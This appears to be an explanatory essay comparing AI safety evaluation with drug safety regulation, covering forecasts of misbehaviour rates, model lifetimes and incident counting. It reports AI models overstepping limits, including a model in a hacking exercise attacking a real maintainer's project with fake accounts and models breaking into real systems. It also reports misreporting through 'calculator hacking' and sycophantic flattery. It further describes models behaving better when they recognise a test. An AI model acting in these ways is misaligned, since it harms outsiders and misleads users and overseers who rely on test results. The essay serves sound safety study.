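Williams and colleagues set their forecasts a harder test by comparing them with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all of them was no better. (The score measured how surprising the real counts would be to someone who believed the forecast.)

Predicting "the same as last time" means using a base rate from the single most similar past case. This required no new testing, and overall it did about as well as the simulation, which reran a large sample of real conversations. It worked because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. A developer doesn't know before release which categories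 will change.

The worst forecast was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The measured rate was 35.2, which was 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. With only five cases, the pattern could be chance. But when a company is deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

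To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again and compared its behaviour with what it had done the first time. The two should have matched, but they differed widely in some categories, which means the simulated setting was not realistic enough. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mostly blame a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but they have not yet published a comparable test of the corrected version.

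In most categories, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. A forecast's accuracy can therefore depend on which weeks it is checked against.

Another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is the timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they improved the simulation, and they registered a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published comparisons use the second set.

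The first set was the only one made entirely before release, and it did not clearly beat either alternative. An advantage as large as the one it had over the standard test would arise by chance about 13% of the time. For the second set, that figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the researchers corrected an error that had made the standard test look worse than it was. They made the correction after seeing the results, and they say the final figure should not count as confirmation.

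### What a simulation can miss

Calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know to have appeared in ChatGPT across the four releases. When they later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it flagged the behaviour, so the method would have revealed it before release if OpenAI had been using it then. That is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

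For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. The researchers infer that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour that frequent would appear roughly 20 times in the sample, and they assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking.

Simulated conversations are unlikely to reveal rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it. With more than a billion users, ChatGPT would probably produce such a failure every day.

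Conversations with earlier models also can't show how people will use a new ability. If a new model is the first that can operate a bank account, nobody will have asked an earlier one to do so.

Simulating an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, is harder than simulating a chat because an agent may run hundreds of commands, each of which depends on the current state of files and websites. Testers cannot safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions side by side labelled the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original code, past tool responses and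 read-only access to some services, that rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

Independent evaluators with no access to a company's records can still make useful forecasts with this method, though less accurate ones. Repeating the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, increased the typical error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

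### Models that recognise a test

The simulation was also meant to avoid evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

Williams and colleagues measured in several ways whether GPT-5.2 can tell tests from ordinary use. In one, they showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of which came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork, and 5.1% of simulated conversations.

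The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as questions worded like an exam or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A model that can spot a test when asked also may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such remarks in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) and in 0.018% of real conversations. They found none in ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics problems.

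Drug trials do not have this problem, because a drug acts on the liver in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Patients know they are in a trial, which can affect how much pain they report or how reliably they take their pills. But researchers can give half of them a placebo without telling anyone who got which, so that any effect of merely being in a trial appears in both groups, whereas tests of language models have no equivalent of a placebo.

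An evaluator can, however, change what a model knows about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The findings come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a test that measured one model's behaviour accurately could make its successor look better behaved than it is.

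Anthropic's measurements also suggest that test awareness is increasing. The company examines a model's internal activity during automated audits and scores whether awareness of being tested influenced any of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

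### A test that reached real people

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was normal for the institute's tests at the time, and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. It went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

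In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue.

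When the researchers asked it separately, Mythos 5 with about four such additions usually acknowledged that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone real, but it kept attacking. Even with 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. Tests that consist only of asking a model what would be wrong may therefore be a poor guide to what it does during a difficult task.

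The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises, different from the original, and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates were much lower for the newer Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

This may be rapid progress, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently tell better alignment from better test-spotting. Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results. GPT-5.5 also had a rate of zero, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected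 to, not because it judged the attack to be wrong.

Anthropic reported much the same result in September, after recreating a similar incident from its own testing. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because the surroundings were in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real situations.

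None of this happened in ordinary use. UK AISI noted in August that the configurations it tested are not for sale, and that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The episode is evidence about how far test results can be trusted, but it doesn't show how often customers encounter this behaviour.

### Released models that their developers corrected

The best-known correction of a released model is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, praise poor ideas, and endorse people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

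OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in its standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so it had no score to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. One suspected cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may reward agreeable answers. If so, the trial users' approval was a poor check, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

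Like the FDA medical officer who objected to troglitazone, the testers noticed a problem before release but could not show how serious it was. The correction came far sooner, though. Flattery is easy to see, and millions of people saw it at once. A subtler change, such as GPT-5.4's threefold rise in calculator hacking, would probably not have caused a public outcry.

More recent corrections have changed a developer's stated conclusions rather than the model itself, as when Anthropic changed its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The disclosures behind the change concerned the British incident and three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected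 the tests to the open internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two traits of the models that earlier system cards had described. One is motivated reasoning, which here means arguing towards whatever conclusion lets the task continue. The other is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Like troglitazone's effect on the liver, these were known problems that turned out to be more serious than the original assessment had allowed for.

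Developers can also relax precautions after release, as the FDA does when it removes a boxed warning. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked too many harmless requests at launch. Anthropic adjusted them for Fable 5.1 to raise fewer false alarms, but kept a wide safety margin because the newer model is better at hacking.

### Why a list of known cases is not a rate

Dividing the number of such cases by the number of models released would mean little, because the cases here are known only through publicity or a company's decision to describe them. Calculating a rate requires choosing a group of models in advance, following all of them for the same length of time and recording the ones where nothing went wrong. For the same reason, nobody can work out how often drugs are withdrawn from Onakpoya and colleagues' collection of 462 withdrawn products.

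The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, the independent evaluation group, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer that never ran such a search would have had no incidents to report, so a simple count would make it look the safest.

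The cases are also not independent. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, and the same faulty setup caused the internet access each time. They are closer to one event than to four, much as the warnings on six blood-pressure drugs came from a single conclusion about the whole family of drugs.

Even the figures that are true rates measure something narrower than the share of released models whose safety assessments needed serious revision. Mythos 5's 9 out of 43 is the share of runs that went wrong for one model, in one kind of exercise, with its safeguards off. OpenAI's 35.2 per 100,000 is the share of ChatGPT replies with a particular fault during two weeks of March 2026.

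## How long does safety evidence last when the product changes?

The figure of 35.2 per 100,000 describes GPT-5.4 as it ran in March 2026. By late November, OpenAI had released five newer versions of its main model, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases and retirements. Most drugs don't change like this. Merck tested the same molecule, rofecoxib, in VIGOR and later in APPROVe, so the second trial could settle a question the first had left open.

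Evidence about a drug builds up for as long as people take it, because the molecule stays the same. When the FDA reconsidered montelukast after 22 years on the market, reports from its first year of sales were still about the same drug.

### When evidence about a drug stops applying

An unchanged drug can still be used in new circumstances. Epoetin's long record in people with kidney disease could not have ruled out the harm that researchers later reported in breast cancer patients. Hormone therapy looked worse than it would have in typical patients, because the women in the trial behind the boxed warnings were older than most women who consider the treatment.

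A new medicine can also change the safety of an old one. If the new medicine slows the liver's breakdown of the older drug, an ordinary dose of the older drug can build up to a level that no trial tested. This can happen even though the older drug's label was accurate at approval and its maker has changed nothing.

In all these cases, the earlier evidence still holds for the patients and conditions it came from. Biologics differ because the product itself can change. Living cells make these drugs, and a larger tank or a new purification step can alter the drug. Manufacturers often change their processes after approval to increase output, improve stability or comply with new rules, and it would be impractical to repeat every clinical trial each time.

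The FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), the American text of an ICH guideline, explains how to decide whether the old evidence still applies. It is advice, not law. The manufacturer compares the product before and after the change. The two need not be identical, but they should be "highly similar", and the manufacturer should know enough about the product to predict that any remaining differences will do no harm. The comparison can end in one of five ways:

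1. The products are highly similar and nobody has reason to expect harm. The old evidence applies.
2. They look highly similar, but the tests cannot detect some differences that might matter. The manufacturer should consider further tests, or studies in animals or people.
3. The tests show some differences, but experience with the product gives good reason to think them harmless. The old evidence applies.
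4. The tests show some differences that could be harmful. More laboratory work is unlikely to settle the matter, so the manufacturer should consider studies in animals or people.
5. The products are too different to count as comparable.

Europe's medicines regulator, EMA (2007), likewise describes a sequence that starts in the laboratory and adds animal or human studies only where necessary.

Small changes can each be acceptable but add up to a large one. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect over time, and suggests using material from the main clinical trials as a fixed reference. It also warns that old tests may no longer be suitable, because a new process can introduce impurities they were not designed to find. Even an improvement can make the old evidence inapplicable, because a product that works much better may not be comparable with the one patients took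 in the trials.

### What changes in an AI system after its evaluation

A developer evaluates a particular set of weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), run with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. The developer or its customers can later change any of these. Work in 2023 on "post-training enhancements" showed that better prompts, tools and surrounding software can make a model more capable without retraining it. Researchers have since also measured effects on models' judgement and on how safely models behave, and some are large.

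New weights usually come with a new version name. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released less than three months apart, 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Switching to another company's model can change behaviour more. When Groq announced that it would stop hosting Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, it recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as one of two replacements. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) compared the two models' answers to 50 cases that called for a decision to approve or decline. Llama approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS approved 6, and their decisions differed on 19 (38%).

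Running the same case three times rarely changed a model's decision, so chance explains little of the difference. But the two models ran with different settings, and Ku planned the comparison only after the models had answered. The 38% is a reason not to assume that a recommended replacement behaves like the original, but it is a poor estimate of how much replacements differ in general.

Changing a model's instructions can matter as much as changing its weights. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write up doctors' appointments. A second model, the judge, checked possible errors in the notes. When the auditors changed only the judge's instruction, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. In another study the paper cites, a prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence,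 as scored by an AI judge, by 24.7 percentage points, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that retested only for overconfidence would have called the new prompt an improvement.

The software around the model affects its behaviour too. The main suspected cause of OpenAI's worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 is a difference in the software that generated replies. The model's weights were the same before and after release. Tools also determine how much harm a mistake can do. In the incidents at Anthropic's testing partner, an accidental internet connection turned simulated break-ins into real ones.

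Customers can change a model's weights themselves by fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on their own examples. The developer's test results then describe a model that the customer no longer uses. OpenAI is ending access to fine-tuning for most customers. It says that even active fine-tuning customers will be unable to start new jobs on its self-serve platform from 6 January 2027, though their existing fine-tuned models will run until the underlying model is retired. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't stop people from fine-tuning them.

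Developers can loosen or tighten a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different restrictions, so a Mythos customer can learn little from Anthropic's report of no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable. Even if the whole system stays the same, users find new tasks for it and attackers learn what it refuses.

The product's name may not reveal any of this. Google Cloud offers names that automatically switch to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14% of mentions of commercial models in research papers specify an exact version. For the rest, a reader can't be sure which set of weights the evidence is about.

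### Models that learn while people use them

Today's commercial models don't normally learn from their conversations. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is looking up stored text, and its weights stay the same. That text works like an addition to the prompt, so it can still change behaviour, but someone can find and delete it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models updated their weights during use. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when the assistant refuses a request, and many have a good reason, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant learns that giving in usually pleases people. After thousands of such exchanges it refuses less often, without any attack or any developer's decision to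 relax the rules.

Retraining a frozen model can weaken its refusals, as continuous learning can, but the developer can test the retrained version before releasing it. When a model keeps learning after release, there is no obvious time to test it. The developer could test it continuously, but the model might learn from the tests how to pass them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state before it must be retested, and asking evaluators to report how long they expect their findings to hold. Neither proposal is based on measurements. In January 2026, this kind of learning had not reached the leading models at scale, so nobody could yet say how quickly an evaluation would go out of date.

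### How long models stay on sale

For now, most evidence about a model expires when the developer replaces it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates a median service life of 16 months from the retirement dates of 141 dated versions of text models, using the Kaplan-Meier method, which allows for models still on sale. The median was 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. Ku and Siddiqui report almost the same overall median, 16.45 months, for 22 retirements at three companies, ranging from 3.9 to 40.3 months. Their sample includes only retired models, which would tend to make lifetimes look shorter.

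The table gives examples from the schedules published by Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), OpenAI and Google Cloud. Release dates for the Claude models and most of the OpenAI models come from endoflife.date.

| Model | Release | Retirement | Months on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 |
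| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 14 |

A list of retired models over-represents short-lived ones, so a better sample is every model released in one year. Anthropic released seven in 2025. Six have retirement dates 12 to 14 months after release, and the seventh, Haiku 4.5, was still on sale in early December 2026 after nearly 14 months.

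These dates apply to the developers' own services for programmers, and some models stay available longer elsewhere. Google Cloud kept Claude Sonnet 3.7 available after Anthropic had retired it, and paying users of Anthropic's chatbot can still talk to Claude 3 Opus, although Anthropic describes it as formally retired.

Most customers leave a model well before it is retired. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models. A typical version's share of revenue fell to half its peak 2.3 months after release and to a tenth after 5.5 months. But the market was growing so fast that the median leading model still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than it had soon after launch. The drop would have been 67% to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as the largest AI developers' revenue. Either way, an old model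 with a tiny market share can still have many users.

### Too short a life for slow harms

For drugs, the median time to a first safety action was between 1.8 and 4.2 years, depending on the study, whereas the median AI model is retired after 1.3 years.

In Doernberg and colleagues' study, 57 of the 396 drugs that the FDA approved after the 2007 reform took effect (14.4%) had a safety action within five years. Half of those actions, about 28, came within the first 1.8 years. If every drug had left the market after 16 months, the five-year rate would have been at most 7%, even though the drugs were no safer.

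AI models get far more use per month than drugs do, so some failures will appear sooner, as the flattery in GPT-4o did. But heavy use doesn't make every harm appear sooner. If a chatbot encourages emotional dependence, the effect may take many months to become clear. By then the person has probably used several models, and researchers would struggle to tell which one caused it. Testing more people can't replace following them for longer, as was also true of ingenol mebutate, the skin gel later linked to cancer.

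Retiring a model also makes it harder to investigate harms discovered later. Dong and colleagues examined 20,575 papers on language technology that had used a commercial model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3% of the papers relied on at least one model that its developer had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Outside researchers cannot recreate a closed model the way chemists can remake a withdrawn drug from its formula.

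Anthropic has committed to keep the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep certain documents about high-risk systems for ten years, but Ku and Siddiqui point out that it doesn't require them to keep the model itself running. An investigator in 2030 might have the complete paperwork for a model that no outsider can test.

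### Old flaws in new models

Retiring a model doesn't necessarily remove its flaws from later versions. Developers often build several versions from one base model and reuse data and training methods, as Zhang and colleagues describe. A flaw can therefore reach the next version in several ways. Calculator hacking, for example, dates from GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Anyone who judged GPT-5.4 only by its few weeks of use in March 2026 would have treated a four-month-old problem as new.

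Regulators can deal with this by looking at the whole drug class, as they did with the pregnancy warning shared by ACE inhibitors. The AI equivalent would be to start a new model's record with its predecessors' known faults and remove each one only when tests show it is gone. Anthropic's system cards do part of this by comparing new models with older ones.

Requests to a retired model fail, so retirement deadlines also push customers towards models with very short records. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 4.5 until 22 January to switch and recommended Opus 5.5, which will have been on sale for four months by then. GPT-5 users have until 11 December. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, which will be about ten weeks old by that deadline and did not exist when OpenAI announced it in June. Both developers tell customers to test the replacement on their own tasks first, but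 a few weeks of testing can reveal only the more common problems.

### Deciding in advance which changes need a new review

The FDA already has a procedure for AI products that change, though it applies to medical devices, not drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency usually reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A later change generally requires another submission. That is awkward for software that its maker hopes to improve regularly, so in 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan.

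The maker submits this plan along with the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it has three parts:

1. A description of the changes that the maker intends to make.
2. The methods for developing, checking and releasing them. The FDA's earlier version of the guidance divides these into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
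3. An assessment of how the changes will affect the device's benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might be to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make that change without another submission. The plan doesn't cover extending the software to look for tumours as well. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a new submission is necessary.

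Most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers who found this called it a missed opportunity.

A developer of a general-purpose model could still borrow the idea. Before release, it could state that its safety findings will remain valid after the system prompt is revised if the model's failure rates stay within set margins on a fixed group of tests, and that any new tool with internet access will require a fresh evaluation. The rules for biologics suggest comparing each revision with the version originally evaluated, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. For clinical AI, Abou Mrad and colleagues also suggest keeping the test cases away from the people making the changes. Once a team uses the results to guide its revisions, the cases no longer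 provide an independent check.

The approach works best when a test measures the harm itself. A stroke that the software misses in a test is the same kind of failure as one it misses in a hospital. For a general-purpose model, researchers have not established which test scores predict harm in use. Under the guideline on biologics, laboratory results may not be enough in a similar situation, when two products differ and the manufacturer doesn't know how the difference relates to safety.

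By that standard, the old evidence might still apply to a revised prompt if it passes well-chosen tests, but new weights would normally need a new evaluation. The old results would still be a reasonable first guess at the new ones, as GPT-5.2's misbehaviour rates were for many of GPT-5.4's.

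## Can AI safety failures be counted as drug safety events are?

A developer that re-evaluates every new set of weights reaches several sets of safety conclusions a year. To measure what share of them later need serious revision, researchers would need a complete list of products, a dated public record of formal corrections, and a way for reports of harm to reach the people who decide on corrections. Researchers already have all three for drugs, but all three are incomplete for AI.

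### What the drug rate rests on

The FDA publishes every approval with its date. Researchers can use the number of approved drugs, including those that never caused trouble, as the denominator when they calculate the share of drugs affected. Corrections such as label changes are also public and dated. Fan and colleagues took the label changes in their orphan drug study from the FDA's MedWatch and Drugs@FDA. Anyone who repeats such a count with the same definitions should get roughly the same answer.

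The reporting system behind the corrections is much messier. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is replacing seven older databases that together received about 6 million reports a year, according to the FDA. Its drug reports come from FAERS, the best known of the seven. On launch day there were 32.8 million drug reports, 2.9 million of which involved a death, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026).

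A report can lead to a new warning in four steps, which FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* mostly sets out:

1. Someone reports a suspected reaction. Manufacturers must pass on the reactions they learn of, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report.
2. FDA staff search the database for patterns. If they find a potential signal of a serious risk, they log it, and the agency adds it to a public quarterly list. At this stage the FDA has not concluded that the drug causes the harm.
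3. Reviewers evaluate the signal. They may look for the same pattern in other large databases, such as those in the FDA's Sentinel System, according to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*.
4. The FDA decides that no action is necessary, or it requires a label change, restricts distribution, suspends or ends sales, or gathers more data.

Few reports reach step two. The FDA published 603 potential signals from 2008 to 2019, a median of 48 a year, according to HCPLive. By the end of that period the database was receiving about two million reports a year, or tens of thousands for each signal. The agency had resolved 413 of the signals by December 2021, and 78% of those led to action, most often a label change.

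Outsiders can count these actions but often can't check the reasons for them. Published studies supported only about a third of the actions, RAPS reports. The analysis behind that figure concluded that the FDA either relies on evidence it doesn't publish or should evaluate signals more thoroughly.

### How missing reports affect the drug rate

Most drug reactions go unreported. A review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, and the rate was no lower for serious reactions, according to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*. The paper also cites an estimate that FAERS receives 20% to 33% of the serious events it should. Even a conspicuous reaction can go unreported. Of 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels off, doctors reported 4% to the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse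 drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

The 83 reports of liver failure on troglitazone are not enough to estimate the number of true cases without knowing what share was reported. If 6% were reported, there were about 1,400 cases, or one for every 1,400 users, which is within the range that Graham and colleagues estimated. If a third were reported, there were about 250 cases, or one for every 7,700 users.

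The published base rates for drugs count FDA actions, not reports. The FDA can act without complete reporting, as it did with troglitazone. But some harms, like rofecoxib's heart attacks, hardly appear in the reports. Because of under-reporting, the share of drugs with a safety action understates the share with a serious undiscovered risk, and the actions that do happen come later than they need to.

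Reports can also increase without any change in the drug. Lakhan lists media attention, regulatory warnings and lawsuits as possible causes. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* attributes the recent growth in reports to better reporting. Aspirin has 492,061 reports in Lakhan's count, presumably largely because so many people take it. The database does not reliably record how many people take each drug, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

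The FDA's system thus has only one of the two denominators, the number of approved drugs. That is enough to calculate the share of drugs that later needed a warning, but calculating the risk per patient requires exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could appear. For AI, the number of released systems should be much easier to get than exposure.

### AI counterparts to the FDA's actions

No regulator keeps an official list of released AI models like the FDA's list of approved drugs. Outsiders record release dates, but anyone counting models for the denominator of a failure rate would have to decide what to treat as one model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, for example, and some developers release several dated versions under one name.

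The numerator needs an equivalent for each of the FDA's actions. The table proposes one set of matches.

| Drug action | AI counterpart | Who decides | Is it public? | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related label change | Revised system card | Developer | Usually | The revision may only correct a chart, and users don't rely on the card for instructions |
| Safety communication | Public account of an incident | Developer, or an outside tester | Only if someone chooses to write one | No rule determines which incidents deserve an account |
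| Boxed warning | Raised risk classification | Developer, under its own framework | Often, at companies that publish their frameworks | Each company has its own scale, and many ratings concern a new model, not one already on sale |
| Restricted distribution | New usage restriction | Developer, sometimes under government pressure | Sometimes; a developer can tighten a filter without announcing it | The reason may be a new law, a new kind of attack or the cost of running the model |
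| Suspension of sales | Rollback to an earlier version | Developer | Usually, if users would notice | The product stays on sale in its older form, whereas a drug has no older form |
| Safety withdrawal | Retirement for safety reasons | Developer | The date is, the reason may not be | Developers retire nearly all models within a few years anyway, and cannot recall open weights |

The developer whose judgement the count would test also makes nearly every decision in the table. Drug companies sometimes withdraw a product themselves, as Merck did with rofecoxib, but the FDA can act if they don't. A count of AI corrections would therefore partly measure how willing each developer is to correct itself in public.

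A researcher could still make the count more consistent by setting a rule in advance. For example, the rule could count a change only if it came after release, responded to new evidence about risk, and either restricted the model's use or raised its stated risk. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update would count, as would Anthropic's change of its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Spelling corrections in a system card and the loosening of Fable 5's safeguards would not. The count would still miss changes that nobody announces.

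### What incident databases record

Most public evidence of AI harm comes from news reports. The non-governmental AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents.

A rising count in either could mean that AI has become more harmful per use, that people use it more, or that journalists write about it more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these possibilities for one type of harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans brought the subject up.

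The database counts are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some entries describe many cases, and when the researchers estimated how many harms each entry covered, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of that increase, including one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

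They then built an estimate from other sources:

1. They estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week from ChatGPT's published user numbers and its share of web traffic.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
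3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.
4. Multiplying the two gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harm per conversation fell by nearly half. Someone who looked only at the incident counts would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

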